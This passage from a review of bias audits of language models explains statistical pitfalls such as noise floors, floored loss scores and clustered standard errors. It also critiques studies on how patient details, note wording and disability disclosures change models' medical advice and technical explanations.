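Because the effect is squared, small effects barely change the flip rate. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50 percent of its answers without a disclosure and 60 percent with it. Two answers without the disclosure differ half the time. An answer with the disclosure and one without it also differ half the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The flip rate therefore equals the noise floor of the original prompt, even though the disclosure raised opioid recommendations by ten percentage points.

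Counting the changes in each direction separately reveals the effect. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would change from "no" to "yes" and 200 from "yes" to "no", a split that chance alone would almost never produce. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs only one answer per prompt if there are enough independent cases. It can still miss an effect if the disclosure raises the probability of "yes" in some cases and lowers it in others.

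Young and Matthews reduced the noise another way, by giving both prompts in a pair the same *seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Two of their 17 models did not support this, so those models' responses to the two prompts were independent samples.

### Scoring the answers

A *forced choice* is the easiest answer to score. Tonneau and colleagues told the model to reply only with yes, no or a salary in dollars, so a program can process millions of replies. But a one-word reply omits the explanation and tone, where much of the overshadowing may occur. The form of the question can also influence the result. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, and found no reliable difference between demographic groups with any of them. However, candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to the largest group difference.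 When the four candidates' applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so these ties are not specific evidence about race.

A forced choice also hides changes in probability that don't change the preferred option, such as a fall from 95 to 85 percent. Yang and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities directly. They swapped the gender in short biographies and asked whether the person was a professor or a nurse. One model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. But changing a man to a woman reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40 percent. This approach requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and it does not work well for long answers.

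*Accuracy*, which requires an answer key, shows whether a change did harm, but gains and losses can cancel out. If a disclosure turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. *Refusal* is an even narrower measure. Goel and colleagues counted explicit refusals, replies that sent the writer elsewhere without engaging, generic reassurance, and replies that the company's safety filter blocked. The counts differed little between identities, even though several models more often blamed the distress on a marginalized identity when the writer disclosed one.

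For long answers, many researchers measure *text similarity*. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The result mostly reflects topic, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), and often misses a "not". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about research grants that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98. Two medical answers could therefore score as nearly identical even if one recommends a drug and the other advises against it.

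*Readability* formulas estimate the school grade needed to understand a text. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, for example, is

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula does not account for equations or for whether an argument is correct. In the Black-Scholes example, the density of mathematical notation fell from 8.4 to 0.2 on Upadhyay and colleagues' scale, but the reading grade fell only from 14.2 to 11.8, which is still roughly the end of secondary school.

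Upadhyay and colleagues built a loss score that compares the content of the two answers. Notation makes up 45 percent of the score. The share of technical sentences in the control answer that have no close match in the other answer makes up 30 percent, the loss of specialist terms 15 percent, and the loss of words such as "therefore" 10 percent. The weights affect which subjects look worst. Physics ranks first of ten with the full score but seventh when notation is excluded.

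A model acting as judge can assess qualities that formulas miss, such as whether an explanation is condescending, but it may have the bias under study. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests whether cues such as the author's stated social identity affect judges' scores. For a general quality score, the judge should see the question and the answers but not the disclosure, although an answer that mentions the user's disability will still reveal it. Goel and colleagues could not hide the disclosure because their judge had to decide how each reply treated the identity. Asking the judge for its reasons is a weak safeguard against bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models often changed their verdicts because of irrelevant cues without mentioning those cues.

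*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that answer order, a known source of bias in model judges, hardly affects the language models of 2026, but that these models mark down padding and still respond to emotional tone and appeals to authority. Length bias is a particular risk because a disclosure may change the length of the answers. Most judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers and one preferred concise ones, whereas *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length preference among 21 judges on one benchmark. A researcher can test a judge for this bias by giving it padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. Judges also favour their own model's answers even when they don't see the model's name, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found with medical questions. This matters less in a matched pair because both answers come from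 the same model.

*Human preference* is closest to what users care about, but it is expensive to collect, and people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Upadhyay and colleagues recruited 100 students and professionals with relevant knowledge to make a total of 300 comparisons. They were not certified experts in every field, so their preferences can't show that an answer was correct.

### When a score cannot fall below zero

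The loss score of Upadhyay and colleagues has a further problem. If *D* is the density of notation in an answer, the notation part is

loss = max(0, 1 − *D*(disclosed) / *D*(control))

An answer with less notation than the control gets a positive loss, but an answer with more gets zero rather than a negative loss. Random variation therefore raises the average loss.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model's answers to one prompt have a notation density of 4 or 6, equally often, and a researcher compares two of these answers. When the first has 6 and the second 4, the loss is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. In the other three combinations it is zero, so the average loss is 0.08 even though the prompts were identical. A plain difference would average zero, because the falls from 6 to 4 would cancel the rises from 4 to 6.

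Measuring the noise floor corrects for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average loss between disclosed and control answers is 0.30. The researcher samples a second control answer to every question and finds an average loss of 0.24 between the two control answers. That leaves only 0.06 attributable to the disclosure. If answers with a neutral self-description have a loss of 0.28 against the control, then 0.04 of the 0.06 comes from adding any personal statement and only 0.02 from mentioning the disability. These subtractions are approximate because noise and real effects do not simply add up in this kind of score.

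Upadhyay and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, so they had no second control answer to compare. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the average loss excludes zero, but the loss score is never negative, so the interval would exclude zero even without any effect, as long as the answers varied. Averaging over many pairs reduces the sampling noise, as they expect, but does not remove the upward bias. Their readability comparison does not have this bias, because the reading grade can rise as well as fall.

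### Testing the difference

Large audits can look more precise than they are. Upadhyay and colleagues combined 500 questions with 26 disclosures and five models, which gives 65,000 pairs. But results for the 130 pairs that share a question are correlated, since every model has more to leave out when a question calls for many equations. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variance that lies between questions, was 0.45.

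*GYROval* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the *design effect*. With *m* pairs per question, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

For this audit, 1 + 129 × 0.45 is about 59. Dividing the 65,000 pairs by 59 gives the equivalent of roughly 1,100 independent pairs, so the true standard error is nearly eight times the naive estimate. Miller found standard errors up to three times the naive estimate in ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions.

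Resampling whole questions, a form of the *bootstrap*, takes the correlation into account without a formula. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every pair belonging to each question drawn. The average of those pairs is one possible result of the audit. Upadhyay and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the averages is the confidence interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would wrongly treat related answers as independent.

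No method makes up for having very few questions. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a noise floor of 13.6 percent with their initial four cases and 8.7 percent with 16. Young and Matthews tested six pain cases by reversing the sign of each case's difference in every possible combination and counting how many combinations gave a result as extreme as the real one. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however strong the effect. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not low enough when an audit makes several comparisons.

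Comparing many models, attributes and outcomes produces false alarms. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study. If no identity had any effect, about 69 of these would still have *p*-values below 0.05 by chance. For each group of seven identities, they used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6 and so on. Across the whole study, they controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. None of the 1,386 differences remained significant after this study-wide correction.

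A nonsignificant difference does not prove that the answers are equally good. To see what an audit could have missed, a researcher can calculate the smallest effect it would detect 80 percent of the time, which is about 2.8 × *s* / √*n* for *n* independent cases whose differences have a standard deviation of *s*. For example, if *s* were 0.4, an audit with 50 cases would often miss a change of less than 16 percentage points. A researcher can also test for equivalence by choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. Young and Matthews found all the pain ratings in their second study equivalent within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

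## Medical and psychiatric cases where patient details sway the model

Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, ran the most direct test so far of diagnostic overshadowing in language models. They reused an experiment in which 232 mental health professionals, mostly from clinical psychology and social work, had judged two short cases, one about an adult with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one about an adult with a substance use disorder. One person in each pair had also lived through a trauma, either a serious car accident that left lingering injuries or a sexual assault by a coworker on a business trip. The experiment tested whether the trauma would draw attention away from the original disorder and towards post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

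The cases stated that the trauma came after the symptoms began, a detail with the same purpose as the bus commute in the 1982 experiment. If someone's compulsive hand-washing started in January, an assault in March cannot have caused it. A trauma can add a second disorder, but PTSD has symptoms of its own, such as flashbacks, and the cases contained nothing that would justify diagnosing it. The correct main diagnosis and treatment were therefore the same with and without the trauma.

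In January 2025, the researchers gave the cases to ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3. Each model answered all eight versions of the experiment 20 times, each time in a new private browser window. Like the clinicians, the models rated several diagnoses and treatments on scales from 1 to 7, then chose one main diagnosis and one treatment.

The trauma greatly increased the ratings for PTSD. Without a trauma, each model's average rating was between 1.0 and 1.5. With the car accident it was between 3.3 and 5.6, and with the sexual assault between 5.1 and 6.2. Ratings for a treatment designed for PTSD rose too, though usually by less. But the ratings for the correct diagnosis hardly changed, with averages between 6.3 and 7.0 in every condition.

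The choices showed much less bias. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude picked the correct diagnosis and treatment every time, but Llama chose PTSD as the main diagnosis in 15 of 40 answers when the person with OCD had experienced a sexual assault.

Wislocki and colleagues count the higher PTSD ratings as bias. Some increase is reasonable, because a person who has been assaulted is more likely to have PTSD, but an average rating of 6 out of 7 is harder to defend when the case describes no PTSD symptoms. Still, the models mostly added PTSD to the correct diagnosis rather than replacing it. Only Llama's choices clearly fit the strict sense of overshadowing, in which the known fact displaces the real cause. Dell'Armo and Tassé found a similar gap among psychologists, whose ratings shifted while their practical judgement stayed mostly intact.

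### Models compared with clinicians

Clinicians chose correctly less often than the models did in the same cases. The table shows the share of correct choices when the case included a trauma.

| Case | Diagnosis: clinicians | Diagnosis: models | Treatment: clinicians | Treatment: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCD, car accident | 64% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| OCD, sexual assault | 46% | 91% | 43% | 91% |
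| Substance use, car accident | 93% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Substance use, sexual assault | 84% | 99% | 38% | 99% |

For the person with OCD who had experienced a sexual assault, 42 percent of clinicians chose PTSD, compared with 9 percent of the models' answers. Clinicians and models gave PTSD almost the same rating in this case, at 5.8 and 5.7. The models seem to treat PTSD as a possibility as readily as clinicians do, and their advantage is that they chose it less often and rated the correct answer higher.

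Not every wrong choice by a clinician was overshadowing. Of the 50 clinicians who chose a treatment in cases of substance use after a sexual assault, 31 did not pick motivational interviewing, the answer the researchers counted as correct. Only 11 of those 31 picked the PTSD treatment. Some of the other 20 may prefer another therapy for substance use. The comparison between clinicians and models also covers only cases with a trauma. Isolating the effect of the trauma in each group would require subtracting the results for cases without one.

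The statistical tests make the difference look more general than it is. The 160 model answers in each row of the table come from four models answering the same few prompts repeatedly, while each clinician answered once. The cases were also brief and close to textbook descriptions, which probably made them easier for models. In a clinic, a patient may mention the assault first and the compulsions only after several questions.

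Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave models 555 interviews in which people talked about their experiences, and compared the models' judgements with diagnoses from a standard clinical interview. When people mentioned protective circumstances, the models tended to discount symptoms and were less likely to diagnose a disorder. A favourable detail can therefore lead a model to miss a mental illness, whereas in Wislocki's cases an upsetting detail suggests the wrong illness. However, protective circumstances can be real evidence of good health, so discounting symptoms because of them is an error only when the symptoms would be enough for a diagnosis anyway.

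### Three causes of a changed answer

Adding a trauma to a case adds an event to the patient's history, whereas most other medical audits change a group label or the words used to describe the patient. Researchers often report all of these effects as bias, but the errors have different causes. An irrelevant event can provide a rival explanation for the symptoms. A group label may lead the model to rely on a statistic that is accurate but irrelevant to the decision. Derogatory wording conveys the writer's opinion of the patient.

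Doctors' errors also have several causes. *Lown Right Care*, an article for American family physicians, lists anchoring (relying on a first impression despite later evidence), premature closure (ending the search once an answer seems good enough) and implicit bias about race, gender or psychiatric illness. Anchoring and premature closure could explain why a trauma in the patient's history displaces a diagnosis of OCD. Audits that change a patient's group label test for something closer to implicit bias.

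### Group labels in emergency cases

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an audit, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, in which Mahmud Omar and his co-authors gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of the patient's background, without a medical reason. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some patients with LGBTQIA+ labels received these recommendations at six to seven times the usual rate.

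A needless mental health evaluation is overshadowing only in the broad sense, unless it replaces a physical examination. A patient with a broken wrist who gets both an X-ray and a psychiatric referral has received bad advice, but nobody has missed the fracture. The income result is not overshadowing in the strict sense either, because poverty is not used to explain the symptoms. But omitting a scan may do more harm than adding a needless evaluation, because the patient may then get no diagnosis.

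In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case that carried certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups. For several marginalised groups, GPT-5 also rated the case as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing, which is hard to explain as a consistent medical judgement.

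Members of the same team then studied a single symptom in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Vestibular Research*. They wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and presented each in 34 versions, one without a sociodemographic descriptor and 33 with a different descriptor each. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers. The questions covered the type of cause, where the patient should go next, brain scans, a bedside balance examination and referral to mental health care.

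The largest differences again concerned mental health, but in the opposite direction. In cases with an ambiguous cause, the models referred Black transgender women to mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than patients without a descriptor. The difference was 9.1 points for homeless Black patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients in general. The income result also reversed, with 4.0 points more brain scans for low-income patients. The results do not contradict those of the *Nature Medicine* audit, because the cases and models differed, but they make it hard to say that models generally treat marginalised patients as psychiatric cases.

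The differences shrank when the case gave clearer diagnostic information. This would be expected if a model treats the label as weak evidence, which matters less when the evidence about the illness is strong. It also suggests that collecting more clinical detail before asking for advice could help. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) instead tried instructing a model to disregard clinically irrelevant information in epilepsy cases.

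These audits compare a labelled case with an unlabelled one, so part of the difference could come from adding any personal detail. Comparing two labels, such as high and low income, avoids this problem. The two million answers about dizziness also come from only 100 cases.

The effects of labels also vary with the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, links most of the biases it found to sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and fewer to education. Responses from Qwen, one of the three, suggested that women needed less pain medication. But Young and Matthews found no reliable differences in pain treatment.

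### When the diagnosis follows the patient's sex

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, recorded the models' diagnoses as well as their recommendations. Yes-or-no recommendations alone do not show why a label changed the advice. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, along with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull, which a brain tumour might cause. Wong changed only the patient's age and gender and gave each version to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini 30 times.

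Claude sent 97 percent of the 25-year-old men to an emergency room but only 7 percent of the 25-year-old women. The figures for GPT were 67 and 7 percent, and for Gemini 23 and 0 percent. At age 65, men and women did not differ in any model. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe throughout, between 7 and 9 out of 10.

Wong attributes the difference to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a rise in pressure inside the skull without a known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Claude and Gemini gave this diagnosis to every 25-year-old woman. For men, the models were more likely to mention a tumour or other mass, which calls for an immediate scan. It is reasonable to suspect IIH in a young woman, but the condition can permanently damage eyesight, so Wong argues that the symptoms are urgent whatever their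 cause and whatever the patient's gender.

Of the results on group labels, this one comes closest to diagnostic overshadowing in the strict sense, because the model chooses an explanation that fits the patient's group and then treats the symptoms as less urgent. But the numbers do not fully support the proposed mechanism. GPT named IIH for 67 percent of the young women and 53 percent of the young men, a 14-point gap, while the gap in emergency referrals was 60 points. Claude named IIH for 87 percent of the 38-year-old women and still recommended the emergency room for all of them. The diagnosis may contribute to the decision, but gender or age must also affect it in some other way. A researcher could test this by stating the diagnosis in the prompt and changing only the gender.

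The experiment used a single set of symptoms, so it can't show how common the problem is. Wong had no doctors' judgements for comparison and acknowledges that the higher referral rate is not necessarily the correct one. Many of the answers that sent women to an ordinary appointment also called for urgent evaluation, so the forced choice between emergency room, doctor's appointment and self-care may exaggerate the difference in what patients would read.

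### Tone, typing errors and spacing

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of changes to patients' messages, none containing medical information. The messages were 61 invented questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, after the researchers had excluded conditions for which gender matters. Two made the tone hesitant or more dramatic. The others added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in lowercase or capitals.

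GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model classified every answer by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other medical resource. The researchers also sampled answers to the original messages again to measure how much they changed by chance, and subtracted that amount. The table shows the remaining change in advice to manage at home, averaged over the four models. The last column shows how many answers switched to home care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

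| Edit | Extra changes in advice (percentage points) | Extra wrong switches to home care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as adding typing errors did, and the margins of error, about three points either way, overlap. Changing the text to lowercase led to wrong switches to home care nearly as often as the gender swap did. As with the paraphrases of Yang and colleagues, anyone who tested only the gender swap would have blamed gender for what looks like a general sensitivity to edits. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the changes as brittleness and do not claim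 that a given edit will reliably push the advice in one direction. Overall accuracy did not change on these messages, so improvements elsewhere offset the harmful switches.

The dramatic tone had the largest effect, but it also made the messages 10 to 15 percent longer, and the smaller Llama model wrote this version. The hesitant tone was meant to imitate patients with health anxiety, so it is the experiment's closest equivalent to a psychiatric label. It produced the second smallest increase of the nine in wrong switches to home care. The increase would probably have been large if the models had dismissed these patients as merely anxious. The researchers recorded only the advice, so a model may still have attributed symptoms to anxiety without changing its recommendation.

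The researchers also found that edits did more harm to advice for women. When they added extra spaces, errors were about seven percentage points more frequent for female patients than for male ones. But the male and female patients were different people with different illnesses, so the types of complaint could explain some of the gap. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. Writing style might be responsible. Other researchers have explored this possibility by asking models medical questions after real conversations.

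A further test used 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. The models had to name the disease, in some versions after a conversation with a simulated patient. Every edit reduced accuracy by between 5 and 9 percentage points, and extra spaces reduced it as much as removing the patient's gender. These similar losses again suggest that these older models were fragile in general, and give little evidence that they reacted specifically to gender.

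### Derogatory language in medical notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of a doctor's note affects treatment. For example, a note might say that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for a patient with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 passages with wording that doubted the patient's account, blamed the patient or disparaged the patient's character. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

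Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, chose one of four treatments for each patient. For the sickle cell patient, the options were a non-opioid painkiller, two moderate opioid doses and a high dose. The least intensive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100. Each note came in 128 versions with different names, ages, genders and other personal details, so the researchers could compare the effects of wording and group labels.

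All nine models chose less intensive treatment after reading the derogatory notes. Altering a single sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as the number of altered sentences rose to seven. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Scores fell most for fibromyalgia patients and least for sickle cell patients. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia patients were affected most because no laboratory test confirms the condition, so a model has little besides the patient's word to rely on. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek changed their choices most, and GLM-5 least.

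The wording had a far larger effect than any of the personal details, including race and gender. Huang and colleagues conclude that newer models have become fairly robust to explicit labels but can still be swayed by prejudiced wording in a note. GPT-5's results on mental health assessments are a reason for caution about the claim that models are robust to labels, since a model may treat groups alike when choosing a painkiller but differently when deciding who needs a psychiatrist.

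The notes differ in content as well as tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the other he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". He swears at a nurse only in the second note. How often a patient exceeds a prescribed dose is relevant to an opioid prescription. In the cirrhosis case, the patient has been sober for 18 months in one note and "claims" to have been in the other, and sobriety can matter for a liver transplant. A model may reasonably treat a clinician's doubt as weak evidence about the facts. To isolate the effect of contempt, a researcher would need notes that differ only in evaluative words such as "insists" or "demanding".

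The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better. In the sickle cell case, the largest opioid dose gets the highest score, although the note describes the patient as asleep but easy to wake. A lower score shows that the derogatory note changed the treatment but does not prove that the new choice was wrong. The 128 versions are also not independent tests, because each disease has only one basic case.

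The researchers also had the models fill in a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes to a patient. Scores fell for every model and every disease, even where treatment changed little. Some of the questions ask how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice or abuse drugs, and a note that accuses him of both directly supports a higher rating. The scores therefore reflect both the models' comprehension of the note and something like dislike of the patient.

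Asking four of the most affected models to reason at length reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. None of these results strictly shows overshadowing, because Huang and colleagues did not ask the models for diagnoses. Language that expresses doubt about the patient comes closest, since it can lead the reader to attribute a symptom to exaggeration and stop looking for a cause.

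### The same case from a doctor or a patient

*Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), the most recent audit, tested whether models answer differently depending on who asks about the same patient. Researchers presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models as if a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient had written them, asked five questions about each case, and collected 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion and gave caregivers and patients simpler advice with more hedging.

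This is close to the loss of depth in the Black-Scholes example, but here the asker's role is often relevant. A patient may not know the terms a psychiatrist uses and cannot prescribe a drug. Simpler wording is a fault only if it leaves out a treatment the patient should know about. The models mostly recommended treatments they rated well, which is mildly reassuring. When asked for a specific type of treatment, though, they more often named options they had rated negatively, usually with conditions attached.

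There is little other evidence on the newest models. Huang's and Wong's tests include models from early to mid-2026, while Wislocki's and Gourabathina's used models that are now at least two generations old. Models outperformed clinicians in January 2025, and their lead may well have grown since, but GPT-5's results show that a newer model is not always less affected by patient details.

### The original clinical case remains untested

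No published study appears to have tested whether a language model still looks for a physical cause of a physical complaint when a psychiatric diagnosis or an intellectual disability is added to the case. Wislocki and colleagues tested whether one psychiatric explanation displaces another. Huang and colleagues mention psychiatric disorders only as a subject for future work.

The closest evidence concerns social attitudes. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, described people with symptoms of conditions such as schizophrenia, depression and bipolar disorder to eight models. They then asked questions such as how willing the model would be to have the person marry into the family. The models' written reasoning contained considerably more stigma than their final answers. One model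 accepted a woman with depression on the grounds that her condition was treatable, which implies that an incurable illness would be a reason to reject her. These results make overshadowing of physical illness plausible, but a model that expresses stigma about a person might still order the right test for that person's chest pain.

The experiment with 60 nurses that Liberati and colleagues reviewed would be easy to adapt. Researchers would give a model the case of the man with a possible heart attack, once with the schizophrenia medication and once without, and ask it how likely a heart attack is and how soon he needs care. A lower estimate for the man with schizophrenia would be hard to justify statistically, because people with mental illness have more physical illness than the general population, as *Lown Right Care* notes. Researchers should not ask which drugs to prescribe, since his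 existing medication might be a good reason to change the prescription.

*Narcolepsy-like presentations in intellectual disability with comorbid epilepsy and obstructive sleep apnea* describes one such patient and warns that clinicians often fail to recognise sleep disorders in people with intellectual disability. A test of a language model could add the disability to an otherwise identical account of daytime sleepiness and check whether the model still recommends a sleep study. A missed recommendation could count as evidence of overshadowing only if the test included many such cases, each with a control paraphrase.

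## What changes when users disclose a disability

Outside medicine, researchers have measured how disclosing a disability changes the technical explanations and personal advice that language models give. Technical questions are a clearer test, because using a wheelchair or a screen reader has no bearing on the content of a proof, whereas people often disagree about whether a disability is relevant to advice.

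### Technical answers

The Black-Scholes example comes from an audit by Upadhyay and colleagues. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: GPT-OSS, Mistral-14B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered 500 questions, 50 from each of ten subjects, with and without the 26 disclosures.

Ten of the disclosures were short statements directly before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 were requests for help in an earlier turn. One user asked how to check door widths in rental flats, and another asked about settings for an eye-tracker that moves the mouse cursor. Some of these requests suggest technical skill. One user programs by voice, and another is blind and plans to attend a physics conference. An expert who knew this would have more reason to include equations.

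The results for physics show how the four parts of the loss score described earlier combine. The average loss was 0.804 for notation, 0.239 for technical sentences, 0.248 for specialist terms and 0.603 for words such as "therefore", so

content loss = 0.45 × 0.804 + 0.30 × 0.239 + 0.15 × 0.248 + 0.10 × 0.603 = 0.53

Notation alone contributes 0.36 of this total.

A separate tone score rises when the answer after a disclosure contains more analogies, phrases such as "simply put", direct address to "you", or remarks that underestimate the reader, or when it contains a new offer to adjust the level. Analogies have the largest weight (0.35) and remarks that underestimate the reader the smallest (0.15). The five weights add up to 1.2, but the researchers cap the score at 1, so an answer can get a high score without showing every sign of condescension. Their combined index is 60 percent content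 loss and 40 percent tone.

Content loss averaged 0.34 and the tone score averaged 0.06. The combined index averaged 0.23, and about nine tenths of it came from content loss. The Black-Scholes pair had an index of 0.68, about three times the average. The pair about ACE inhibitors, where the answer kept its technical vocabulary, had an index of 0.04. The table shows the results by subject, including the two most heavily weighted parts of content loss.

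| Subject | Content loss | Notation | Technical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Art | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Computer science | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Finance | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Sociology | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Sports | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Geography | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Medicine | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

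One of the overall figures does not fit this table. Upadhyay and colleagues put the average loss of technical sentences at 0.695 for the whole audit, which is higher than the figure for every subject except art. The ten subjects average 0.43, and the overall average should be close to that because each subject supplied 50 questions. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

### What chance can explain

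The average content loss has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.39, but a score that can't fall below zero would have a positive average even without an effect. The paper's supplement doesn't compare two control answers, which would have shown the average score that chance alone would produce. The researchers did test the weights by drawing 1,000 random sets, and physics, mathematics or art came first every time. This makes the ranking of subjects more credible, but it doesn't help separate the effect of the disclosure from chance.

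Chance alone, however, could not raise the average notation loss above 0.5, apart from a small sampling error. If the disclosure had no effect, the control answer would have the denser notation in at most half of the pairs. Only those pairs have a loss above zero, and the loss in each is at most 1. The average for physics is 0.80, so something other than chance removed notation from the physics answers. In the other nine subjects the average is below 0.5, and chance could account for a large part of it. The loss of technical sentences has no such limit, because two answers to the same prompt may have few closely matching sentences.

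The physics answers lost most of their notation but only about a quarter of their technical sentences, one of the lowest figures in the table, so some of the notation loss may be a change of format. The program that measures notation looks for mathematical markup, Greek letters and units, so an equation in words or plain characters adds little to the score. Spelling out an equation could be meant to help a user with a screen reader, but that would not explain doing it for a user who is deaf or uses a wheelchair. Upadhyay and colleagues do not break down the notation loss by disability, so their results do not show how much of it might be accessible formatting.

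The change in reading level is better evidence that the answers became simpler. The average reading grade fell by 0.86, from 12.7 to 11.8, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.21. Chance would raise the grade as often as lower it, so it is an unlikely explanation. But the drop is small, and the disability may not have caused it. The control prompts contained no neutral self-description, and the control conversations had no earlier turn. An answer about eye-tracker settings probably gives short, practical instructions, and a model might keep writing in that style when the user moves on to physics. The same might happen if the user had first asked about a printer.

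Human raters also favored the control answer, by a much wider margin. They saw the two answers in random order, without the disclosure, and chose the one that gave them better access to the knowledge they had asked for. They chose the control answer in 82.4 percent of trials and the answer after the disclosure in 3.6 percent, and had no preference in the rest. (These percentages do not match whole numbers out of the 300 evaluations, so some responses may be missing.) In 65.3 percent of trials, they also judged that the model had simplified the content without being asked.

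How strongly the ratings show that answers got worse depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, which they do not report. If they chose pairs with a high content loss, they would have favoured pairs in which the control answer happened to be fuller, and raters would prefer the control answers even if the disclosures had no effect. If they chose pairs at random, the ratings would be strong evidence, because raters would prefer each kind of answer about equally often if the answers differed only by chance. Even then, the ratings would not separate the effect of the disability from that of the extra text.

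### Differences between disabilities and models

Comparing one disclosure with another avoids some of these problems, because both answers follow a personal statement and both scores are about equally noisy. Upadhyay and colleagues compared cognitive disclosures, such as autism and dyslexia, with sensory and motor ones. Content loss was only 0.013 higher for cognitive disclosures, which could be due to chance. This result is consistent with models simplifying for any disability, but also with the score mostly reflecting noise and the added text.

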